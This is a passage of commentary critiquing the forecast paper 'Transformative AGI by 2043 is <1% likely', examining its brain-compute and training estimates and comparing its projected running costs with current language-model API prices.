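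Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought Cotra's estimate of the brain's computing power was much too low. They added about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, citing the seven-layer network Beniaguev used to imitate a simulated neuron. They added another two because a neuron is always deciding whether to fire, even when it stays silent, and arrived at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Both additions are doubtful, because Spieler and colleagues have since imitated the same simulated neuron with a far smaller model, and Carlsmith had already counted the computation for deciding whether each neuron fires separately.

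Their estimate of the length of training was more optimistic than much of Cotra's range. They preferred to base it on a human lifetime, because the genome holds only billions of bits and so could hardly store the results of an evolutionary computation many times larger than a lifetime's. This argument is weak, since it can take a very long search to find a short answer. With their higher figure for the brain, a lifetime of training comes to about 10^30 FLOPs, and another method gave them nearly 10^35.

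*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates a 0.4 per cent chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less will exist by 2043. The estimate is the product of the probabilities of ten steps. The least likely step, at 16 per cent, is that the cost of running the system falls far enough. The paper calculates that 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour at 2023 prices.

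Running costs have turned out to be a much smaller obstacle for the work that language models can already do. Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output. At that price, a model producing 100 tokens per second, or 360,000 an hour, costs about 76 cents an hour, plus a charge for the text it reads. The model uses 10^13 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80 per cent chance that the requirement for human-level AI falls within a range that starts at 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much. They expected the computing power a dollar buys to grow by about 27 per cent a year, but Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49 per cent.

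None of this refutes their forecast, which sets a much higher standard than Mistral Large 4 meets and has 17 years left. The forecast also doesn't depend mainly on their estimate of the brain's computing power. If the running cost were certain to fall far enough and the other nine probabilities stayed the same, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4 to 2.5 per cent. The rest of their pessimism comes from doubts about algorithms, fast learning, robots, chip production, regulation and war.
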